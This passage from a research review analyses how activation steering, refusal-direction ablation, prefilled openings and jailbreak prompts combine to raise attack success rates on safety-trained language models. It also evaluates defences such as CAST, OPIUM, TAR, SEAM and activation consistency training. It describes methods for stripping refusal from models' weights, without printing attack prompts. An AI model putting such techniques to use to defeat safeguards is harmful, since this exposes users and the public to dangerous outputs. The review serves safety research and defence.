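Results were more suggestive on two models with stronger defences, again tested on 50 requests. On a Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breaking, compliance steering alone had an ASR of 2%, CoP alone had 52%, and the two combined had 70%. On gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 6%, 62% and 84% respectively. Neither model answered any request without an attack, so the interaction is the combined ASR minus the sum of the separate ones. This is +16 points for both models, with a margin of error of 18 or 19 points each. The average is about +16 ± 13, which hints that steering and jailbreaks may compound more on models that refuse firmly, as a threshold model predicts.

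Xiong and colleagues trace the damage to the first few tokens of the answer, where steering changed the model's next-token probabilities most, as the shallow-alignment account would predict. Steering also moved the internal representations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. In a two-dimensional map of Llama 3's activations, compliance steering moved 61% of harmful prompts to the harmless side, and JSON steering moved 58%. Such maps distort distances, so the percentages are only illustrative. They also don't correspond closely to the damage, since compliance steering got nearly twice as many harmful answers from Llama 3 as JSON steering did.

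### Steering away from needless refusals

Safety-trained models often refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five ways to reduce this with activation edits:

- Difference in means is the usual subtraction of averages, here compliant answers minus refusals of such requests.
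- A linear probe uses the weights of a classifier trained to separate the same two groups.
- A supervised steering vector comes from training a vector directly to make good answers more probable.
- Rank-1 representation fine-tuning combines the probe's objective with that direct training.
- Partial orthogonalisation finds a direction for false refusals, removes some of its overlap with the direction for justified refusals, and then ablates the result.

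The first four methods add a vector, and the last is a form of directional ablation. All five versions in the main test were designed to preserve justified refusals. For the four steering methods, the examples to imitate included harmful requests paired with refusals.

Goyal and Daumé used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, first alone and then with each of 25 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, for 2,500 combinations. Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. The table shows the share of harmful responses, converted from the paper's safety scores, with ranges covering the five methods.

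| Model | Plain, unedited | Plain, edited | Jailbreak, unedited | Jailbreak, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 2–13% | 45% | 64–75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 7–15% | 40% | 45–58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% | 4–13% | 8% | 16–23% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8% | 4% | 40% | 50–56% |

Refusal of plain harmful requests largely held. Only the linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B and three of the methods on Llama 3.2 3B reduced it significantly. Resistance to jailbreaks fell with every method on every model. (The paper's "35%-55% drop" for Llama 3.1 8B is relative to the starting safety score. The drop in percentage points was 19 to 30.)

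Including harmful requests in the training examples did not prevent this drop in jailbreak resistance. Steering with difference in means lowered Llama 3.1 8B's resistance by 28 points with or without them.

### Why disguised requests suffer more

Goyal and Daumé looked at activations at the last token of the prompt and found that adding a jailbreak prompt moves harmful requests towards the region that harmless requests occupy. An edit that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region would then also make it more willing to answer harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a two-dimensional projection of activations, and the study didn't test whether moving a request within that space changes refusal.

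The explanation can mean two different things for combined attacks. One is that the jailbreak brings a request closer to the cut-off. This ordinary threshold effect fits Llama 3.1 8B reasonably well. With difference-in-means steering, adding log-odds predicts 67% for the combination, and the observed figure is 73%.

Gemma 2 2B fits the threshold model less well. Difference in means raised its jailbreak rate from 40% to 56%. In the threshold model, a shift of that size should also have raised the rate on plain requests from 8% to about 16%, but the measured rate fell to 4%. All five methods raised the jailbreak rate and lowered the plain rate on Gemma. Partial orthogonalisation did the same on Qwen, where the jailbreak rate rose from 40% to 52% and the plain rate fell from 12% to 7%.

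The starting rates are uncertain by about 5 points because they come from only 100 plain requests, and the five Gemma results share the same starting rate. Chance could therefore explain some of this. Taken at face value, though, the edits affect plain and disguised requests differently. Perhaps models refuse obviously harmful requests through one process and doubtful ones through a more general caution. If so, removing that caution would make a model more helpful with requests about prop knives but less able to resist a disguised request for something dangerous.

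How Goyal and Daumé chose each edit's settings probably widened the gap. They picked the settings that maximised compliance with harmless but suspicious-sounding requests minus compliance with plain harmful ones. This favours edits that keep the model refusing plain harmful requests, but it doesn't account for whether the model still refuses disguised ones. A developer tuning a product would probably choose settings the same way, and a test on plain requests would then make the model look safer than it is.

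### When steering lowers the success rate

Steering can also make jailbreaks fail. In the *Safety Pitfalls* study, some vectors cut ASR by up to 50 points. One of them represented opposition to LGBTQ rights, and another represented willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Both point partly along the refusal direction, and this overlap explains the drop in ASR better than the vectors' meanings do. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

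Reversing a vector usually reversed its effect on safety. Li and Kasneci found the same on Qwen2.5 7B, where steering against their three traits reduced the average attack success rate by 27 points under GCG and by 18 points under the persona template.

On Llama 3.1 8B, however, steering in either direction could weaken refusal. At the strongest negative setting, ASR rose by 24 points under AutoDAN and by 19 under the persona template, but responses to plain requests remained as safe as before. Reversing a harmful vector is therefore not a reliable fix. A large enough disturbance in any direction may damage refusal, as random vectors occasionally did in the work of Korznikov and colleagues.

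### Repairing the vectors

The simplest repair removes the refusal direction from the steering vector. Across Li and Kasneci's seven conditions, steering raised the average ASR on Qwen2.5 14B from 9.0% to 26.8%, and this repair lowered it to 18.8%. The repair undid less of the rise on the other two models, about 13% on Qwen2.5 7B and 15% on Llama 3.1 8B. For the worst combination of vector and attack on Llama, ASR stayed at 51%.

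Li and Kasneci's own method, Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering (CAST), searches for the direction whose removal best preserves the probability that answers to harmful requests start with refusal words. The search is constrained so that the vector keeps its intended effect and false refusals don't increase. When they dropped both constraints for one vector on Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points.

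CAST brought the average attack success rate down to 7.5% on Qwen 14B (9.0% unsteered), 15.7% on Qwen 7B (24.5% unsteered) and 2.3% on Llama (1.5% unsteered). The search used prefix injection, refusal suppression and the persona template, but CAST also worked against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. In the main comparison, no attack's success rate was more than 4.6 percentage points above its unsteered rate.

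The repair has fairly small drawbacks. On Qwen 14B, positive steering kept only about 75% of its intended effect. On Llama, the repaired vectors raised the false refusal rate on borderline harmless requests by up to 4 points compared with the originals. Each vector also needs its own search. When Li and Kasneci reused an average of three learned directions on a fourth vector, for sycophancy, the rise in ASR on Qwen 7B fell from 10.6 points to 4.7.

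STEER-BIND, a preliminary idea from Xiong and colleagues, changes the examples used to build the vector, pairing 50 harmless instructions with compliant replies and 50 harmful requests with refusals. They tested it only on Llama 3 8B. ASR on plain requests was 5% with STEER-BIND, 36% with compliance steering and 4% without steering. Under CoP, the corresponding rates were 76%, 93% and 73%.

The gain under CoP is uncertain because the paper's main experiment gives 81%, not 93%, for CoP with compliance steering on the same model. Measured against that figure, STEER-BIND lowers the rate by 5 points instead of 17. It is also unclear how much usefulness the model retains. It refused 1% of harmless prompts with STEER-BIND and 2% without steering, a difference of one prompt if the test again used 100.

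Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, adjust the vector v by matching the model's internal states at a later layer:

L(v) = ‖z(v, benign) − z(v₀, benign)‖² + λ‖z(v, harmful) − z(0, harmful)‖²

In this loss, v₀ is the original steering vector, z is the internal state at the last token of the prompt, and λ sets the weight of the safety term. Minimising L makes the model behave as it would with the original steering on benign prompts and with no steering on harmful ones. The vector keeps its original length, so the optimisation can't succeed just by weakening the steering. It needs only 32 benign and 32 harmful prompts.

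Steering Qwen2.5 7B towards corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 28.7% to 45.0%. With OPIUM, the ASR was between 26.6% and 34.7%, depending on the settings. The lowest rate is only 2 points below the unsteered model's, well within the margin of error for 320 requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR with OPIUM was below the unsteered rate of 25.6% at every setting reported.

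Aravindan and colleagues also applied OPIUM to a vector that strengthens refusal. On Qwen, the original vector cut ASR from 32.5% to 14.1%, but full compliance with harmless but suspicious-sounding requests fell from 56% to 38%. OPIUM raised that compliance to 61%, but ASR rose to 27.5%, which erased most of the safety gain.

All of OPIUM's safety tests used plain harmful requests. The edits in Goyal and Daumé's study passed that kind of test but failed under jailbreaks, so OPIUM's results are weak evidence of how it would handle combined attacks. Of the three methods, CAST has by far the strongest evidence of protection against combined attacks.

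## Refusal-direction removal combined with prefilling and jailbreak prompts

Kuo and colleagues found that adding a prefilled opening to abliteration nearly doubled the attack success rate on one safeguarded Llama model and cut it by about a third on another. They tested two open-weight safeguards, TAR and SEAM, which were designed to stop people from fine-tuning refusal away, but neither abliteration nor prefilling involves fine-tuning.

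### What TAR and SEAM train for

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) prepares a model for fine-tuning attacks by simulating them. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model that already refuses and repeat three steps:

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples.
2. Measure how far the copy now prefers harmful answers to refusals.
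3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would leave a copy preferring refusals.

In symbols, training minimises

λ₁ · E[L_safe(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

θ is the model's weights, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over several kinds of attack. L_safe is a DPO loss, which is low when the attacked copy tends to refuse. L_retain penalises changes to the model's predictions and residual stream on harmless text. Tracing how a change in θ would carry through dozens of fine-tuning steps takes too much computation, so the method computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to θ.

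TAR improved refusal only modestly. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, jailbreak prompts from HarmBench succeeded 63.9% of the time on average with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. It was much better at blocking access to hazardous knowledge. Accuracy on biosecurity questions after the attacks was 35% with TAR and 70.5% without a defence, compared with 25% for guessing. Even these results may be fragile, since *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reports that small changes to the test set-up can make TAR much less effective.

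SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Suppose g_a is the gradient of the model's loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of its loss L_b on harmless ones. One fine-tuning step of size η on harmful data changes the harmless loss to about

L_b(θ − ηg_a) ≈ L_b(θ) − η g_a·g_b

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, train the model to minimize the cosine between the gradients of its harmful and harmless losses. Once the cosine is negative, each training step towards harmful answers raises the harmless loss, making the model worse at ordinary tasks. Another part of the objective raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more of these steps, and a third part trains the model to refuse.

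Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on Llama 2 7B with kinds of harm that its training had left out. At the highest learning rate, fine-tuning raised the unprotected model's harmfulness score from 5 to 77.5 out of 100. The SEAM model scored 0, but its average on general tests fell from 50.9% to 26.6%, so an attacker would have little use for it.

Abliteration avoids both TAR and SEAM because it neither fine-tunes the model nor follows the gradient g_a. TAR simulates only fine-tuning attacks, and SEAM's damage occurs only when someone follows g_a. Tamirisa and colleagues also state that they did not design TAR to resist jailbreak prompts.

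### Abliteration and prefilling on safeguarded models

Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their TAR models differ somewhat from the original because the simulated attacks ran for 4 to 16 steps instead of 64. A HarmBench classifier labeled each answer as harmful or harmless. The last three columns below show the rate predicted by each yardstick for both attacks together, based on the other conditions.

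| Model and requests | No attack | Prefill | Abliterate | Both | Adding points | Independent success | Adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM 1B, BeaverTails | 5% | 14% | 38% | 61% | 47% | 47% | 65% |
| SEAM 3B, BeaverTails | 3% | 20% | 41% | 80% | 58% | 53% | 85% |
| SEAM 8B, BeaverTails | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% | 77% | 75% | 89% |
| SEAM 8B, AdvBench | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% | 103% | 96% | over 99% |
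| SEAM 8B, HarmBench | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% | 102% | 94% | 99% |
| TAR 1B, BeaverTails | 4% | 3% | 16% | 11% | 15% | 19% | 12% |
| TAR 3B, BeaverTails | 6% | 3% | 22% | 13% | 19% | 24% | 12% |
| TAR 8B, BeaverTails | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% | 30% | 33% | 40% |
| TAR 8B, AdvBench | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% | 71% | 67% | 85% |
| TAR 8B, HarmBench | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% | 31% | 51% | 31% |

The results for the two SEAM models give no evidence that prefilling or abliteration makes the other attack stronger. Kuo and colleagues found that the 3B SEAM model answered 20% of requests with prefilling, 41% with abliteration and 80% with both. The combined rate is 22 points higher than simple addition predicts, but adding log-odds predicts 85%, slightly more than observed. The same is true of the 1B SEAM model, so both results are what the threshold model would produce. The best sign that one attack strengthens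 the other is still the unprotected 3B Llama's log-odds interaction of +0.6.

Adding prefilling to abliteration did not raise the attack success rate on the 8B SEAM model, where abliteration alone already worked well and prefilling alone was weak. Kuo and colleagues also find that prefilling helps less on larger unprotected Llama models, raising the success rate by 15 points at 1B but only 7 at 8B.

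TAR held up better on BeaverTails, but its protection was uneven. On HarmBench, the 8B TAR model gave harmful answers to 29% of requests without any attack, compared with 7% for the unprotected model. The paper's abstract, however, reports rates below 10% before the attacks. TAR also reduced ordinary performance more, lowering the 8B model's MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 47.4%.

Results on small models from other families vary just as much. With SEAM on a Qwen model, prefilling alone reached 34%, abliteration alone reached 16%, and the two together reached 63%. With TAR on a Gemma model, abliteration alone reached 76%, and adding prefilling lowered this to 66%.

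Differences of 10 or 15 points in these results deserve little weight. Kuo and colleagues give two sets of figures for the 1B Llama with SEAM on BeaverTails. Abliteration reached 38% in the first set and 23% in the second, while the combined attack reached 61% and 75%. Their tests of smaller budgets give a third figure for abliteration alone, 43%. They don't explain these discrepancies, which are as large as many of the interactions in the table.

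*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* supports the basic finding that these safeguards leave models open to easier attacks. It tests three models, including a 1B Llama with a self-destructive safeguard, against malicious system prompts with prefilling and, separately, against refusal ablation. Both attacks substantially increased harmful responses. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* describes the same attacks and benchmarks as Kuo and colleagues, with almost the same range of results, so it is probably another version of their study and adds weaker support. The prefilling results also don't fully support its conclusion that current defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". If refusal in these models depended only on the first few words, a compliant opening should have worked far more often than 6% to 13% of the time on the 8B SEAM model and on TAR outside HarmBench.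 However, a single generic opening is a weak test, and Struppek and colleagues had much more success with many openings.

### Why a second attack can reduce success

Kuo and colleagues tested 21 combinations of model, safeguard and benchmark. Adding a prefilled opening to abliteration lowered the attack's success rate in eight of them, seven of which involved a safeguard.

For the smaller TAR models, the effect of prefilling alone can explain the drop. Prefilling without abliteration lowered the 3B model's rate from 6% to 3%. If it has the same effect on the log-odds after abliteration, the rate should fall from 22% to 12%, and the observed rate was 13%. The drop could also be chance. With 100 requests in each condition, for example, a difference of 9 points would be within the margin of error.

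The 8B TAR model's results on AdvBench are harder to explain. Prefilling alone raised the rate from 4% to 13%, but adding it to abliteration lowered the rate from 62% to 43%. All three yardsticks predict at least 67% for the combination.

One possible cause is that the opening was generic and did not mention the request. An abliterated model that would have answered the question directly may instead continue the opening with something vague or harmless. Kwon saw an extreme case, where a compliant opening that promised a poem produced no harmful procedures.

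The combined attack may also produce more garbled text. TAR had already reduced the model's general ability, abliteration changes its weights further, and the prefilled opening makes it continue from text it might not have generated. The judge scores garbled replies as failed attacks, so separate counts of refusals, garbled replies and harmless answers would be needed to show which explanation is right.

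A fixed opening makes the answers from different edits more alike, which could also lower the score, because extra attempts help little when they all succeed or fail together. The share of requests on which at least one attempt works could fall even if the success rate of each attempt stayed the same or rose slightly.

None of these explanations makes the model safer against someone who has the weights, because that person can try abliteration with and without the prefilled opening and keep the more useful answer.

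### Ninety-six edits and one opening

The abliteration rates above for 8B models are based on the best of 96 edits, one for each layer at each of three strengths, while prefilling used a single fixed text.

Kuo and colleagues also measured how well smaller searches work on these models. A "chosen" edit in this table is the one that worked best on a separate set of requests.

| Safeguard and requests | No edit | One random edit | One chosen edit | Ten chosen edits | All 96 |
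|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 2% | 4% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 0% | 4% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 1% | 5% | 8% | 93% | 93% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 5% | 6% | 15% | 26% |
| TAR, AdvBench | 4% | 13% | 30% | 52% | 68% |
| TAR, HarmBench | 29% | 30% | 40% | 61% | 77% |

On average, 10 chosen edits achieved 85% of the full search's success rate, and 20 random ones achieved 60%. Against SEAM, the attack works without a large search. One chosen edit was enough on two benchmarks, and five reached 90% on HarmBench.

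The TAR results are much less convincing as evidence that abliteration removes refusal. On BeaverTails, a random edit did no better than no edit, and the best single edit gained one point. The 26% appears only after combining 96 attempts. If each edit slightly changes which requests the model answers, without making it answer more of them, the combined total will still grow. A fair control would apply 96 equally large edits in random directions, or sample the unedited model 96 times. On AdvBench the chosen edit reached 30%, so abliteration seems to have a real effect there.

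Kuo and colleagues describe the combined attack as abliterating the model and then adding the opening, but they don't state how many edits they tried. The SEAM results suggest that they again searched through many. On HarmBench, the chosen edit alone reached 8% and the opening alone 10%, so one edit with one opening seems unlikely to have reached 87%. The TAR results don't settle the question. Ten random edits without the opening reached 44% on AdvBench, almost the same as the combined attack's 43%. A smaller search in the combined condition could therefore explain the apparent drop from 62% to 43%.

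Another problem is that the paper reports conflicting totals for TAR. The HarmBench totals differ (33% and 77%), and on AdvBench, abliteration reaches 62% in the main results but 68% in the budget results, although the paper describes both as the same search. The SEAM totals agree. On HarmBench, 77% fits the other budget results better, since five random edits already reached 52%.

This disagreement can reverse the conclusion about the combined attack. If abliteration alone reached 33%, the combined rate of 38% is 7 points higher than adding the two attacks' separate effects would give. If it reached 77%, the combined rate is 37 points lower. The HarmBench result for TAR therefore can't show whether the two attacks strengthen or weaken each other. The drop on AdvBench appears with either total, but its size is uncertain.

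Kuo and colleagues also give some evidence of why prefilling might still increase compliance after abliteration. They compared an abliterated 1B Llama's activations on harmful and harmless requests after it had written 128 tokens. Its activations on the harmful requests it answered had moved towards those on harmless requests. The model refused every harmful request whose activations had stayed distinct, but it also refused several whose activations had moved. This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from a two-dimensional projection of 100 harmful requests. It fits the idea that a model can lose much of its internal separation between harmful and harmless requests and still refuse, in which case a compliant opening could get it to answer.

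### Ablation with jailbreak prompts

Jailbreak prompts seem to add very little once an edit has removed the refusal direction from the whole model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues tested this on twelve 1B models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). The models came from three pretraining runs on the same data, each followed by the same safety fine-tuning with the examples in four different orders.

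For each model, the team computed a refusal direction and removed it from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. They then sampled 20 answers to each prompt and measured the average share that were not refusals. These rates reflect a typical attempt, whereas Kuo and colleagues reported best-of-96 rates.

| Average share of answers that were not refusals | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts |
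|---|---|---|
| Unedited models | 26.4% | 48.9% |
| Models without their refusal direction | 94.1% | 96.3% |

Ablating the refusal direction raised the rate on plain requests by a factor of 2.8 to 4.3 in all twelve models. Removing a random direction from three of them changed the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. When Chang and colleagues took the refusal direction from the same layer and token position in every model, the rate at least doubled in only ten of the twelve.

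Ablation raised the non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts by 47 points, while adding jailbreak prompts to ablated models raised it by only 2. Saturation predicts this pattern, but the result is weak evidence for it because ablated models still refused only 6% of plain requests, so jailbreak prompts could add at most 6 points. If the two effects were additive in log-odds, the combined rate would be 97.7%, close to the observed 96.3%. The plain and jailbreak prompts also contain different harmful requests, so the conditions are not fully matched.

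The judge checked whether a model refused, not whether its response was harmful. Human labels showed that it often counted refusals as answers on jailbreak prompts. Correcting for this lowers the unedited models' answer rates on these prompts from 46–51% to 27–30%. The true gain from adding ablation to a jailbreak may therefore be larger than 47 points, unless the judge made similar mistakes on the ablated models.

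### How much of a jailbreak acts through the refusal direction

Chang and colleagues' main finding offers a better test of whether jailbreaks and ablation work through the same mechanism. Models from different pretraining runs are vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks, even when their training data are identical. Across 150 models and more than 3,200 jailbreak prompts, the success rates of individual prompts correlated at 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models from runs on different data.

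The team then tested whether the refusal direction could explain these differences. For each prompt, they measured the component along the refusal direction in a model from one run. They then set the component along the refusal direction of a model from another run to that value, adjusted for the two models' different scales. If this component fully explained the differences, the edited model should fail on the same jailbreaks as the first model.

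Across 12 pairings of models, the edit closed 49% of the gap in agreement between models from separate runs and models from the same run. Assigning the same values to the wrong prompts moved the edited model's pattern further from the other model's, so the effect depended on matching each value to its prompt. The experiment changed only one component at one layer, and other layers or directions may account for the rest of the gap.

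This is stronger evidence for a shared route than similarity between vectors, because the researchers changed the component and observed which jailbreaks then worked. It also agrees with Ball and colleagues' earlier finding that jailbreaks work partly outside the refusal direction. A jailbreak prompt should therefore be partly redundant with directional ablation, but could still help if ablation leaves many refusals in place.

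An experiment by Chang and colleagues also supports the threshold model of combined attacks. They steered one model along its refusal direction while giving it jailbreak prompts. As they moved from steering away from refusal to steering towards it, the share of non-refusals fell steadily from 74% to 21%, compared with 48% without steering. Mild steering hardly changed the relative success of different prompts (the correlation between before and after was about 0.99), as we would expect if steering shifts every prompt's score by a similar amount. With the strongest steering the correlation fell to about 0.87, so the threshold model works less well there.

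The refusal directions themselves don't transfer directly between pretraining runs. They were almost at right angles to each other, and removing another run's direction left the rate on jailbreak prompts at 48%. But runs can use different coordinates for similar internal signals. The team fitted a rotation that matched the activations of one model to those of another, and used it to convert the direction. Removing the converted direction raised the rate to 94%, nearly as high as removing the model's own. (Chang and colleagues caution that the rotation's accuracy did not predict how well the converted direction worked, so they don't claim to have recovered the same direction.)

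Differences between pretraining runs also limit what we can learn about combined attacks from a single model. When two models came from different pretraining runs, the most successful of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both in only 27% of comparisons, even with the same data and safety training. When the models shared a pretraining run, it was the same in 67%. A prompt that makes an edit much more effective on one model may therefore add little on another, and comparing one 3B model with one 8B model can't separate the effect of size from chance differences between the two training runs.

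## Reasoning models that think before they answer

Nearly all the models discussed so far start answering straight after the prompt, so they mostly settle on refusing or complying within a few words. A reasoning model first works through the request in a written chain of thought, which gives it a second chance to settle on refusing. Even if an attack has weakened refusal by the end of the prompt, the model can still write in its chain of thought that the request is harmful, and it then writes its answer with that text in its context.

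In symbols,

P(harmful answer | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(harmful answer | x, c)

where x is the request and the sum runs over every chain of thought c the model might write. An attacker can change which chains the model writes, how it answers after a given chain, or both.

### How much the thinking decides

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, had four open reasoning models write five chains of thought for each of about 2,400 harmful or borderline requests, and then five answers to each chain. A judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (a specific, convincing harmful answer). On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned to imitate chains of thought from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.21 across all five chains to 0.11 within a single chain. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b it fell from 0.045 to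 0.003. These drops indicate that the request alone did not determine the scores and that the chain of thought also affected them.

The thinking seems to matter mostly at its start. On requests where the thinking made the most difference, the distilled Llama often settled the outcome in its first sentence, while gpt-oss-20b settled it more gradually. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a linear probe on the model's state at the first thinking token. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy across four models. Once a model had written the first fifth of its thinking, new continuations from that point seldom changed the outcome. The text sometimes swung between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but about three quarters of those swings came when the outcome was already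 nearly certain.

These findings are compatible. A probe can be right 88% of the time even if some requests are still undecided, and a chain of thought can carry a decision through to the answer even if it rarely reverses one.

It is less clear where poorly defended reasoning models lose their refusal. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the refusal signal drops at the first generated token. Forcing a single safety-related word there cut the distilled Llama's attack success rate on one benchmark from 37% to 4%. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) studied the same model among others and found that the signal stayed high during the thinking and dropped in the last few tokens before the answer. Disabling a small set of attention heads that reduced refusal brought the attack success rate below 10% in poorly defended models. The two papers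 measure the signal differently, the first with directions from related chat models and the second with a trained classifier. Both interventions worked, so both positions probably matter.

### Steering with the thinking kept, rewritten or removed

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested the two places together on the distilled Llama. They computed refusal directions from harmful and harmless requests at the end of the prompt and at the end of the thinking. Then they steered the model away from refusal on 100 JailbreakBench requests, all of which it refused without steering. In some conditions, they kept the original chain of thought and let the model rewrite only its answer. In others, they removed the chain or used one the model had written under steering.

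| Steering during the answer | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| End-of-prompt direction | Original | 39% |
| End-of-thinking direction | Original | 43% |
| None | Written under steering | 48% |
| End-of-prompt direction | Removed | 70% |
| End-of-prompt direction | Written under steering | 94% |

Steering only the answer failed on most requests, whichever steering direction was used. Swapping in a compliant chain of thought without steering failed on slightly more than half. Steering succeeded on most requests when the model had no chain of thought to follow, and on nearly all when it followed one written under steering.

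Four of these cells cover every combination of steering the answer and replacing the chain. If the two effects add in percentage points, making both changes should give 87%, and the observed 94% is well within the margin of error of about 14 points. If they add in log-odds, the prediction is 95% or more. So the two changes contribute separately, as the paper argues, but the results show no sign that either strengthens the other.

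Reaching 94% also takes less work than the table suggests. An attacker who leaves steering on gets a rewritten chain of thought automatically, so this "pair" is one ordinary activation edit. The 39% comes from a more unusual setup, in which the attacker steers the answer but keeps the chain of thought from an unsteered run that ended in refusal. One such chain in the paper ends with a plan to decline politely. Keeping it is a lot like prefilling a refusal, which Qi and colleagues found was enough to make even pretrained models refuse.

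Yang, Meier and colleagues conclude from the 70% that the original chain actively counteracts steering. That conclusion depends on the rate with the chain removed and no steering, which they didn't report. If that rate were 31%, steering would add 39 points with or without the chain, and the 70% would not be evidence of counteraction. The actual rate may well be lower than 31%, since Yin and colleagues found that cutting the thinking short made this model refuse more often. But the model had refused all 100 of these requests when it did think, so removing the thinking could only reduce the number of refusals.

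The 0% baseline is also odd. The model apparently refused all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, yet *First Token Matters* reports a 45% ASR for the same model on the same benchmark. Steering away from refusal raised that ASR to 75%. Different sampling settings or judges might explain part of the gap between the baselines. On 50 hand-labelled responses, the judge used by Yang, Meier and colleagues correctly classified 84% of refusals and 88% of other answers.

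### Why ablation alone can look stronger or weaker

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, found that directional ablation alone raised ASR on Qwen3 14B from 11% to 91%. The ablated model wrote its own thinking under the edit, so this result should be compared with the 94% figure rather than the 39% for steering alone on the distilled Llama, which came from a different kind of experiment. Compared this way, the results mostly agree.

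Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated refusal in four reasoning models, using one direction taken from the end of the prompt and another averaged over the chain of thought. The first three numeric columns show the share of 487 held-out requests that each model refused. The last two show the mean harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, on 24 requests that all four models had refused before the edit.

| Model | Refused, unedited | Refused, prompt direction | Refused, thinking direction | Score, prompt direction | Score, thinking direction |
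|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 39% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 30% | 4% | 4% | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60% | 9% | 8% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93% | 7% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.52 |

On the distilled Llama, whether the edit mostly fails or mostly works on the 24 hard requests depends on where the direction is extracted. On the other three models, the prompt direction does slightly better. The extraction point can't fully explain the Llama result, though, because Yang, Meier and colleagues reached 94% on the same model with a direction from the end of the prompt. They contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues contrasted refused requests with answered ones. Yang, Meier and colleagues also steered instead of ablating, and steering can overshoot. Because the two papers differ in both respects, we can't tell from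 them which difference matters.

Differences in scoring widen the gap further. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave unfinished responses a score of 0. After the prompt-direction edit, gpt-oss-20b failed to finish 40% of its chains, so its mean score of 0.56 implies a mean of about 0.94 for the responses it finished. The yes-or-no judge in the steering experiment was more likely to count an attack as successful. For example, the paper presents one answer to a request for malware as compliance, but that answer lists some broad approaches and then recommends studying cyberdefence instead. A judge using a graded scale would probably have given it a low score.

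Ablation hurt performance on harmless tasks more in these reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. Scores on benign reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value, while Arditi and colleagues saw changes of at most 1.5 points on general tests in their largest chat models. This loss might matter to an attacker who wants help with a hard technical problem.

### Training the state before the thinking

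If the outcome is mostly settled by the time the thinking begins, a defence could act at that point, as activation consistency training (ACT) does. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) introduced ACT and compared it with output-level consistency training, which trains a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applied both methods to five reasoning models.

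ACT takes pairs of prompts, a plain harmful request and a jailbreak version of it, and minimises

L = Σ ‖h(jailbreak) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h is an activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the matching activation in a frozen copy of the original. The sum covers every layer, but only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. These are about six formatting tokens that close the user's message and open the model's thinking. A second term keeps activations on harmless requests from changing.

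A model trained this way should start thinking about a disguised request in the same state as it would for the plain version, which it is much more likely to refuse. The defence therefore relies on the original model's refusal of plain requests, and would do little for a model that never refused them. Training needs only about 100 harmful pairs and 100 harmless requests, with no example answers.

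Shah and colleagues tested the result against an adaptive attacker, a language model they trained by reinforcement learning against each defended model separately. The attacker made 40 attempts at each request, and they counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked.

| Model | No defence | ACT | Output-level training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 100% | 14% | 36% |
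| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 0% | 30% |

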